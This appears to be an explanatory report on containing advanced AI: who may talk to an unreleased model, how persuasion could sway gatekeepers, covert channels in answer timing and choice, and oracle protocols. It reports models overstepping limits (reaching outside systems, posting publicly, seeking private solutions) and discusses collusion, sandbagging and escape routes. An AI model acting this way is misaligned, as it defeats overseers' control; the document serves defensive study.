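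Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Converted to votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant by itself (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. This doesn't fully explain its small effect, because people whose conversations offered more chances were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. The comparison also somewhat favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert messages were weeks old. But even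 among people whose conversations offered a chance in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was only 0.099 standard deviations.

### From survey participants to gatekeepers

None of these experiments tested a trained gatekeeper who had been asked to relax an AI's containment. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people auditing it, but their participants were rating British policies or giving away small sums of money.

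Knowing about an attempt to persuade gives only limited protection, and that result probably does carry over. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people in the open conversation rated the chatbot as 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. Training may help, since a short lesson in AI literacy gave some protection in a 2026 study that Velez and colleagues cite. Starting out opposed is not complete protection either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for supported it afterwards, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

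The small effect of covert persuasion is less reassuring in a laboratory than in everyday life. An ordinary user rarely mentions basic income, but an operator who is testing a system may discuss its behaviour, tests and restrictions all day, which would give the system frequent chances to influence the operator's views on them.

The effect sizes measured in surveys don't carry over to gatekeepers. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey has no consequences, whereas a gatekeeper who breaks a rule may lose their job or cause a disaster, and has colleagues who will ask why. Suppose a gatekeeper's support for releasing the system is 5 out of 100. A shift of 14 points, about what the AI achieved in the 2026 experiments, would raise it to 19, and the gatekeeper would still refuse. Nobody has measured how such scores relate to the chance that a professional will break an explicit rule.

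A laboratory also has to worry about its most persuadable operator, and the experiments mostly report averages. Suppose a conversation has one chance in 1,000 of leading an operator to do something forbidden. Ten operators who each hold two conversations a day for 50 days will hold 1,000 conversations. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the conversations would not be independent. But the calculation shows how a risk too small for any of these experiments to detect could still be large for a team that talks to its system every day.

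Talking to LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that it was sentient. He had been checking whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He took his case to managers, who rejected it. He also invited a lawyer to represent the model and published an edited transcript. In 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, then dismissed him that July.

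Lemoine did not release LaMDA, and nobody has shown that the model was trying to get him to do anything. His own religious and moral views clearly influenced his conclusion. But LaMDA was weak by today's standards, and talking to it still contributed to his decision to pass confidential material to the public and bring in an outsider on the model's behalf. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims, so an average over all of them would have shown almost no effect. Babcock and colleagues had listed the risk that an employee might deliberately release a system for ideological reasons, and Lemoine's case suggests that talking to the system can help form or strengthen such reasons.

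### Why a ban need not apply to public chatbots

*Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 analysis of oracles, argues that developers should forbid long, undirected conversations between an oracle and its operators. A long conversation gives the system time to learn about a person and try different approaches, and an undirected one lets it choose the subject. This leaves room for brief exchanges on a set question. The 2016 rule makes no exception for short exchanges.

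Either rule can look absurd today. More than a billion people use AI, and hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, often at length and about anything they like. Some of these chatbots run on models that beat champion debaters in the 2026 experiments. If persuasive ability alone justified a ban, developers should already have shut those chatbots down.

*The AGI Containment Problem* applies its rule only to an "untrusted" AGI, and the argument depends on that word. A persuasive system is dangerous to talk to if it may use that ability to pursue bad goals of its own. Developers have had some chance to look for such goals by the time they release a system. After release, a customer who becomes convinced that a chatbot deserves its freedom has no container to open, but a member of the laboratory's staff may have one.

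Developers haven't proved that their public models have safe goals. They have judged the evidence strong enough to accept the remaining risk, sometimes with too little care, and commercial pressure affects that judgment. Trust is therefore a matter of degree, and a team can't justify two-way conversation with a new model just because the previous one is on sale. Millions of harmless conversations with the previous model are evidence about its goals, but only weak evidence about the goals of a successor with different training.

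Persuasiveness also can no longer determine which frontier models a team may talk to. If the first threshold of 2016 means being more persuasive in text than a human expert, leading models crossed it by 2026. Applied literally, the rule would then forbid conversation with every new frontier model until its developers had some reason to trust it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview resembles a short and partial version of that policy.

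### Restrictions short of a ban

A team can remove some of the advantages of conversation and keep the rest, starting by fixing the topic. If an operator may ask only about a chemistry problem, the system has few natural openings to discuss its own release, and an appeal for freedom would stand out in the transcript. Users of the covert assistant noticed its bias slightly, even though it had instructions to be subtle. Velez and colleagues also suggested that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. Fixed topics are less useful for studying the system's goals, because those conversations have to be about the system.

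Short sessions help less than one might expect. The AI-box games lasted at least two hours, but conversations in the opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes in 2026 and an average of nine in 2025. Most of the conversations in these experiments would have finished within a half-hour limit. Limiting the amount of text may be more effective. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short messages at human speed in 2026, its persuasive effect fell by about 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. It was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so the restriction only removed its advantage over people.

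Resetting the system's memory after every session stops it from accumulating knowledge of each operator. The operator still remembers earlier sessions, though, and can grow fond of the system or sympathetic to it. The team also has to keep the transcripts out of later training, because a new model trained on its operators' chats could learn how to persuade those same operators, even if every reset is perfect. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. When that model chose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9.

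Delays can apply to the system's replies or to the operator's decisions. Holding each reply for 90 seconds gives the operator time to think, but the 2026 experiment also shortened the replies, so the effect of the delay alone can't be separated out. The evidence is better for making people wait before they act. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, held five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later disowned the decision, describing it as a phase that had lasted some time. A rule that nobody may loosen the container within a month of talking to the system would let much of the effect fade, provided the operator did not keep talking to it.

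Adding readers makes it harder for a system to succeed by persuading one person. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, including a version in which the AI could talk secretly to each member, but left it to others to try. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, suppose a forbidden change needs the consent of both the operator and a second person, and the system has one chance in 1,000 of persuading each of them in each conversation. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a failure falls from 63% to about 0.1%. If they talk to each other, and a convinced operator can win over the second person one time in ten, the chance is about 9.5%. The second person therefore gives much better protection by reading the transcript separately, without first hearing the operator's case.

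All of these restrictions can apply at once, but nobody has measured how well the combination works against a system trying to get round it, so a team that relies on it is partly guessing.

### Conditions for a ban

A complete ban on two-way conversation between people and a contained system seems justified when four conditions hold together:

1. Nobody has good evidence that the system's goals are safe.
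2. The team cannot rule out that the system could persuade its own operators, even after allowing for their training. The top of the estimated range matters here.
3. Somebody in the conversation could cause serious harm that others could not catch or undo in time, by loosening the container, approving a release, carrying information out, or persuading a colleague who can do these things.
4. Lighter restrictions would leave too much risk, or the team has no sound basis for judging how much they would leave.

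If one condition fails, the team can usually allow some conversation. A highly persuasive system with a long and convincing safety record fails the first condition. A small model that can barely hold a conversation fails the second. The third is the easiest to change, because a laboratory can choose operators who have no power over the container and have people who have never talked to the system handle every request for a change. This does not help if the operators decide whether the model is safe to release, because the model could then get released by misleading them.

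The team that finished training its model this evening clearly meets the first two conditions. It also meets the other two, because some of the forty colleagues maintain the network and nobody has tested any restrictions on a model this strong. Nobody should chat with the model tonight. The team can run automatically marked tests while it removes the operators' access to the container's controls and arranges for separate readers. If the first results are reassuring, two or three operators could then begin short sessions on fixed topics while the rest of the colleagues wait.

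## Who may have contact, from training to release

A team that bans conversation on the first night still has to decide who may talk to the model once the ban ends. The choices, roughly in order of increasing exposure, are nobody, a few trained operators, the whole staff, outside evaluators, selected customers and the public. Other AI systems don't fit this order, because a model may exchange messages with them on its first day of training.

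OpenAI divides the path from training to release into three stages. During research, it trains and tests a model inside a container. During internal deployment, staff use the model for ordinary work outside the container, and during external deployment, OpenAI offers it to customers. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and the reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

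### Training without people or a live internet

A model can go for weeks without contact with anyone while programs set its tasks, mark its answers and adjust it. It then has nobody to persuade, but the team learns only about the things they thought to measure.

The model can also do harm without talking to a person. OpenAI keeps tight controls during research partly because a training run involves enormous numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. A model at this stage also hasn't finished its pre-release safety training and checks. Researchers sometimes run much larger setups than customers do. 日本時事新聞 gives the example of 10,000 agents (copies of a model that use tools and act in many steps) that OpenAI put to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

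OpenAI doesn't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the models use a stored copy of the web instead. A model can practise searching this copy without its queries reaching website owners or anyone who could answer them. But the copy goes out of date, and some tasks need a live service. Kitson also reported that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

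OpenAI adopted these rules after several failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause also covered using those models with tools.

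The September incident shows how long a human decision can take. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A faster switch would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came before the decision. Now, if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, without waiting for a human decision, and security staff get an alert. Model output also stops if the central system itself fails.

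In October 2026, Anthropic similarly disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, as Kitson reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations. With a live connection, the people on the other end are in contact with the model without having been asked, even though test designers may think of the evaluation as private.

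### Choosing and protecting the operators

Trained operators are usually the first people to talk to the system. They can ask follow-up questions and notice odd behaviour that no automated test covers. They also face whatever persuasion the system is capable of, often without earlier users' experience to guide them.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues recommended careful screening and training, but didn't specify what the screening should look for or what the training should teach. They also pointed out that the high stakes could put operators under stress and lead to mistakes, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies.

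Background checks for work with state secrets are a partial model for screening. They look for debts, divided loyalties and other problems that a foreign agent could exploit, and a persuasive AI system might exploit some of the same problems if it learned of them. But the checks were designed around human recruiters, and nobody has a proven way to identify people who would resist a persuasive AI. A laboratory might well choose badly if it assumed that its most technically skilled staff were the safest. Blake Lemoine took up LaMDA's cause despite his technical skills and his job testing its output.

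Training can at least give operators a routine. They can study transcripts of persuasion attempts, learn which subjects to refuse, and practise reporting anything that made them want to bend a rule. An operator who reports feeling sorry for the model has done the job properly. If managers punish such reports, operators will soon stop making them. The 2017 guidelines suggest varied drills to test a related measure, which is to have people outside the experiment supervise it as it runs.

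The guidelines also cover people who work near the system but never talk to it. Babcock and colleagues worried that a message could reach somebody who didn't understand why an action mattered. An electrician, for example, might plug in a cable without knowing that it would connect an experiment to the internet. They proposed that researchers identify actions like this so that laboratories can warn the people around an AGI. The warning can be a short rule that people can follow without training in AI safety: connect nothing and restart nothing in this room without a work order from a named person, whatever instructions appear on a screen or printout.

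An AI laboratory could separate the operators, who talk to the system, from the gatekeepers, who can loosen its container. The guidelines do not propose this measure, which comes from other high-security work. Banks don't let the clerk who enters a large payment also approve it. Crews who handle American nuclear weapons work under a two-person rule, and each person knows the task well enough to notice a wrong move by the other.

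These rules need some adapting because a bank assumes that a fraudster would have to recruit the clerk and the approver separately, which is difficult and risky. A contained system may talk to every operator every day, so two operators who check each other could both have heard the same argument. A gatekeeper who never talks to the system won't hear the argument directly, but even an operator acting in good faith can pass it on in a request for a change. A standard form with space for the change, the test that requires it and its end time leaves less room for advocacy than a meeting does.

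The laboratory with forty staff could probably spare seven people to serve as three operators, two transcript readers who work separately, and two gatekeepers. A startup with three employees cannot fill these roles and would have to find a gatekeeper outside the company or wait longer before allowing conversation.

### Opening the model to all staff

The main reason to let staff use a model before its public release is that they use it on long, messy tasks that no test designer would think of. At OpenAI, giving staff access means the model leaves the container. It may then be able to reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal computing systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can now affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

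According to 日本時事新聞, before this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat while it reasons. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see what the new model would have done in the same situations, without giving it access to real work.

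OpenAI then monitors all staff use of its most advanced models, looking especially for confidential data leaving the company. It also adds filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up as they are for the public. Staff who use Codex must by default turn on a further check that judges potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

General staff access makes separation of duties much harder, because the engineers who maintain the container also use the model. They may even use it more than other staff, since OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually test the container for weaknesses, and the engineers need to read the reports. A company could give these engineers only an older model for their other work, and it could have people who use neither model approve changes to the container. Both arrangements would slow the engineers down, but they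 would keep at least one person's judgment independent of the models.

### Outside evaluators

A company that wants to release a model has a financial reason to judge it safe, and outside evaluators check that judgement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

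Evaluators with only a test account can learn how a model behaves, but they can't learn whether the company has ignored a warning about it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let some evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to evaluators who could publish their conclusions.

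Сизов (2026) reported the terms for the six METR staff in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

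| | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, through company laptops, offices and internal tools | Material within a scope agreed with each organisation, in a secure area on site |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Their own findings |
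| What the company may do | Require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but not veto publication | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

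The right to describe redactions soon mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories that applied to the six embedded staff. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

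Readers of that assessment have to trust METR much more than if they could see the evidence. They can at least see where the gaps are, and METR was free to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to reach that view.

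Outside evaluators add risks because more people hold the company's secrets, and some of them may talk to a model that nobody has yet shown to be safe. If evaluators have no control over the container, a model that persuaded one of them could not get released directly, but it could still benefit from a favourable report. Evaluators therefore need training and separate readers as much as operators do. They may also become too friendly with the company. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Access does not guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

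### Selected customers and the public

Selected customers get access because they can do something useful with a model that would be dangerous in other hands. Anthropic chose on this basis the software maintainers who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI vets applicants to similar programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

Vetting can confirm who somebody is and where they work, but it cannot guarantee that they will keep their password safe. The developer also doesn't control the staff, contractors and computers of each partner organisation. A partner that publishes a description of a software flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it gives attackers the same information, so it may need to withhold the result that made the access worthwhile for weeks. Partners see the model's answers, but they don't need to see the developer's internal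 records.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the same person could talk to the strong model about a history essay and get the weaker one for a question about hacking. A policy table for this arrangement would need to specify which subjects each person may discuss with the strong model, not just whether they may use it.

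Babcock advises that publishing a system's output is much riskier than showing it to developers. One reason is the number of readers. Suppose that one reader in 100,000 would act on a harmful suggestion. The expected number of such readers is 0.00005 among five developers and 10 among a million members of the public. The developers are probably less likely to act on it than this rate implies because they know what they are reading, while the public includes people who are unwell, desperate or looking for such a suggestion.

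Publication is also very hard to reverse. A developer can delete a file from an internal drive and ask the five colleagues who read it what they remember, but once a text is public, strangers can copy it and other companies may train their models on it. Many members of the public will find faults that the developers missed, which is a good reason to publish eventually. The developers can first have a few trained people read the material and decide whether it is safe to circulate.

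OpenAI does more testing before general release than before staff use. It runs automated attacks on the model's safeguards, publishes a system card, and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during staff use. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for dangerous use across accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. Investigators often find such a pattern only after some damage has happened.

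### Messages that the system sends first

A policy that lists only who may question a system doesn't cover messages that the system initiates. OpenAI described such a case in July 2026. It had asked an internal model to improve the training of a small language model, using a public benchmark, and to post the results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed those instructions and opened a public request to add its code, although the container should have blocked outside access.

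Nothing suggests that the model was trying to manipulate anyone. It had found a real improvement and submitted it where the benchmark's instructions specified. But OpenAI had not approved the message, and the people who read it could not have known that it came from an unreleased system acting outside its permitted channels.

OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. An unreleased OpenAI model had influenced a competitor's model through a public website, where neither developer's rules for staff conversations applied. The idea was useful and harmless, but if it had been harmful, OpenAI would have closed the request too late. This is good evidence for Babcock's view of publishing.

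This was one of the failures behind OpenAI's pause in staff access. OpenAI built new tests, improved the model's ability to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and in the several weeks from then to July 20 it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

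A communication policy therefore needs a list of permitted destinations as well as permitted people. Emails, public posts, web forms, support requests and code submissions all count as outgoing messages. By default, nothing should leave an untrusted system unless an operator has read it and a rule allows its destination. Reading 500 routine messages a day would be tiresome, so a team could let some fixed types through automatically, such as a test result sent in a set format to an internal address.

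The July case also shows why an instruction cannot replace a restriction. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Before a test, someone should read the materials the model will see and remove any requests to contact outsiders. The team should still block the connection, because the reviewer may miss some requests.

### Keeping AI systems apart

Developers often want AI systems to exchange information. One model may grade another's answers, monitor its actions or work with it on a large project. Each is a form of contact, so the policy table should include other AI systems as well as people.

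Contact between systems can let a message travel further than the team intended, because a system can influence everyone it can reach through a chain of permitted contacts. Suppose a contained model may send messages to a scheduling assistant, the assistant may email all staff, and staff may post on the internet. The model then has a three-step path to the public, even though it may not contact the public directly. A person or program along the path may stop a harmful message, but the policy should not count on this unless somebody has given them that task. A monitoring model that reads an untrusted system's output should therefore be able to send an alert or stop a job, and not much else.

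Tests need particular separation, because the capability estimate depends on them. *The AGI Containment Problem* includes test isolation among the things a container must provide. Suppose that two copies of a model take the same exam and each would solve 60% of the questions alone. If their successes are independent and they can share answers, together they solve

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

Each copy might then score 84%, and the team would overestimate what one copy can do. The real gain would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. Systems could also make the team underestimate them by agreeing on which questions to get wrong, and their matching results would make the low scores seem reliable. A message from an earlier test could also undo a memory reset by passing on to the next copy what its predecessor had learned about the operators.

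Some evidence supports these concerns. During the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion in July, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart passed messages to one another. In a different case, OpenAI reported that its long-running model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem, and tried to obtain them. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations before restoring staff access, the new safeguards missed a case in which the model, without good reason, tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines.

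Shared hardware makes separation harder. Two tests on one computer may use the same processor, memory and storage, and the software that divides these between them has to work perfectly. OpenAI had its own models attack the container, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication between isolated tasks among the weaknesses they found. OpenAI then built new ways to detect such hidden communication, Kitson reported. A team can avoid much of the problem by running sensitive tests on their own machines, or one after another with a full wipe in between. It could reserve this for the tests used to decide who may talk to the model, since an error in those affects every later choice.

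### What the law requires for internal use

Some law now covers the internal use of unreleased models, but it lets developers choose who may talk to those models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks.

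The European Union's AI Act attaches most of its duties to models that a company places on the European market, so fewer of them apply to a model that only staff use. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the Act, to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal deployment, where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

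None of these limits how many employees may chat with an untested model, requires a gatekeeper who has never spoken to it, or specifies what its first operators must know. But California does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises that only trained operators will talk to a new model, letting untrained employees chat with it could break the law. A company that made no such promise would have much more freedom to choose who talks to the model.

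## Narrow answers in place of conversation

After a team has chosen its operators, it can also limit how the system answers them. If conversation is too dangerous, the operators can write a short list of possible answers in advance and let the system pick one. An engineer might ask which of two alloys will crack first and get "A" or "B". The system never writes a sentence, so it can't flatter the engineer, offer a bargain or build an argument, and it can hide very little information in its choice.

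Restricting a system to narrow answers limits only its output. The system still receives questions, and a long series of them could reveal a good deal about the people asking.

### How many bits an answer carries

An answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and *n* such answers carry at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. An answer that the operator could have guessed carries less.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
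|---|---|---|
| 20 answers of "yes" or "no" | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | About 32 | About 3.5 billion |
| Ten probabilities to three figures | About 100 | About 10³⁰ |
| A page of ordinary prose (3,000 characters) | About 3,000 | About 10⁹⁰⁰ |

The figure for prose assumes one bit of information per character, a common rough estimate for English. English carries so little information per character because readers can guess much of what comes next. A system could fit several times as much on the same page if it wrote text that reads oddly.

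An answer of 20 bits can spell out four letters, too few for an argument, and an answer of 100 bits can spell out 21. The 200-word messages that moved opinion by about 7 points in the 2025 persuasion experiments each held roughly 1,200 bits.

Small changes to the list of allowed answers can noticeably change how much information the system can send. Allowing "undetermined" raises the total number of bits for 20 questions by 58%, though this may be worth it, because otherwise the operators can't tell a confident answer from a guess. Rounding makes a larger difference. Ten probabilities rounded to the nearest 10% carry about 35 bits instead of 100.

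The count of possible outcomes has to include everything the operators can observe. A yes/no question has three possible outcomes if the system can refuse to answer. Delays also carry information. If the operators can distinguish 16 different delays, each answer can carry up to 4 extra bits, so 20 yes/no answers can carry up to 100 bits instead of 20. A simple program can remove most of this extra information by holding every answer until a fixed time and recording late or missing answers as "undetermined".

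Computer security has long had the same problem. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, retells an example from Lampson's 1973 work on confinement. A program handles a customer's private data and also produces a bill, which goes to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson advised removing such hidden channels where possible, and otherwise reducing how much data they can carry as far as possible while keeping the system useful.

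Schroeder de Witt argues that a cap on bits may not be enough for capable AI systems, because they can use their few bits to reveal the most damaging fact. A random bit of a medical record reveals almost nothing, but one well-chosen bit can reveal whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. A cap therefore limits harm only if the harm takes many bits to do. In this example two programs work together against the customer, whereas an operator does not usually collude with the system under test. Still, an operator who asks whether it is safe to connect a machine to the network can do plenty of damage by acting on a one-bit answer.

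### Safe questions

In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy tried to limit what an answer could do as well as how much it could carry. He called a question safe if a human being could find the answer without any help from the system. The protocol runs roughly as follows:

1. People write a question that they could answer by themselves, given enough time.
2. They reduce it to two possible answers that seem equally likely to be right.
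3. A group of experts reviews the question.
4. A simple program, which has no power to release the system, shuffles the two answers and passes them in with the question.
5. The system picks one, and the program passes that single bit out.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and they seem equally likely to work. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets its cure, three years later. Assuming that exactly one of the cures works, choosing by coin toss would give an average wait of 4.5 years. An honest answer from the system about which to try first cuts the wait to three years, and a malicious one lengthens it to six. The system can therefore delay the cure by at most 1.5 years compared with the coin toss average.

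This is better than limiting the number of bits, because it limits the consequences directly. It holds no matter how clever the system is, provided the scientist would test both cures anyway and neither is dangerous to test.

Shuffling the answers only prevents the system from using a pattern of "first" and "second" to send a message to an operator who sees just the chosen cure, because neither position has a fixed meaning. The system can still tell which cure each position stands for and choose the one whose effects suit it.

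The conditions are hard to meet outside simple examples. Experts who can't tell which cure is better may be wrong to think the odds are even. Two answers with even odds can also have very different side effects, for instance if one cure requires growing a modified virus and the other doesn't, so the reviewers would need to compare the consequences as well as the odds. They might also approve a hundred questions one at a time without noticing what the answers add up to.

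The people running the protocol may also tire of its restrictions. After a year of excellent answers, somebody will probably propose letting the AI choose among three options instead of two, and then letting it add a sentence of explanation. Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last. He hoped his protocol would let people benefit from superintelligence while delaying the harm from it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

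Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, another version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, dropped the requirement that people be able to answer the question themselves. As a deliberate worst case, they assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one output it could write would eventually lead people to release it. If such an oracle could write anything it chose, it would write that output.

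A low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list *L* of answers that people believe to be safe. The operators can write the list by hand. They can also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages, but nobody knows how to measure this length, and it surely depends on the question.

The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people hear the answer. Suppose the operators ask which company's shares will do best next week. If the company it names comes in at rank *r*, the reward is

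*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list. With 11 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the third best earns 0.8 and the worst earns 0. The operators have received at most 3.5 bits.

Operators can also reward an oracle for answering questions that have no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. If they ask which research project deserves money, they can fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge this subjectively, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they are looking for.

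An oracle's reward has to depend on one answer only. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles creates the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a team that considers 5 bits safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The team might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if the team can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before starting the second oracle. If the team can only judge the two halves together, the oracles could both earn a reward by each supplying half of a dangerous message.

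The same caution applies to 20 yes/no questions. Each answer gives one bit, so a team that trusts only 5 bits passes its limit at the sixth question unless it checks and settles the answers as it goes. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) considered an oracle that answers only yes or no and that people reset after every answer. He concluded that it might in principle still get a dangerous message out, but that it was unclear whether this could work in practice.

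### How a yes or no can steer people

The main objection to all of these schemes, given in *Thinking inside the box*, is that an oracle can influence the world through the content of its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how the answers could subtly change events in ways that lead to the oracle's release. The answers need no persuasive language to do this, because the operator's question gives them their meaning.

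Suppose an operator asks a contained AI system yes-or-no questions to find out why tests keep failing. The system answers yes when asked whether the fault is in the container's software, whether it is in the filter that blocks outside connections, and whether the tests would run properly without the filter. After these 3 bits, the operator has a theory and a plan in their own words, and may defend them to a gatekeeper more stubbornly than they would defend anything the system wrote.

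A related problem is that a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought the worst questions were those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Better questions have the same best answer whether or not people hear it. Asking which of ten bridges will need repairs first is probably fine, because the answer doesn't affect how fast a bridge rusts, but asking which of ten banks will fail first is not, because the answer could start a run on that bank.

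Operators can limit themselves to questions whose answers they can check before acting on them. If a question has a settled answer and the operators will certainly check it, a system gains nothing by lying and loses their trust. This limit rules out "should we" questions, which have no settled answer, and most forecasts.

Occasional checks are much weaker. If a system lies once in 1,000 answers and the operators check a random 10% of the answers, they have a 10% chance of catching the lie. They would do better to check every answer that somebody intends to act on and skip the trivial ones.

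Very short answers are often the hardest to check. If an operator asks whether a 600-digit product of two large primes of similar size has a prime factor ending in 7, a "yes" gives the operator nothing to test. The factor itself has about 300 digits, or 1,000 bits, and any computer can confirm it at once by division. A team that wants answers it can check may therefore have to accept longer ones.

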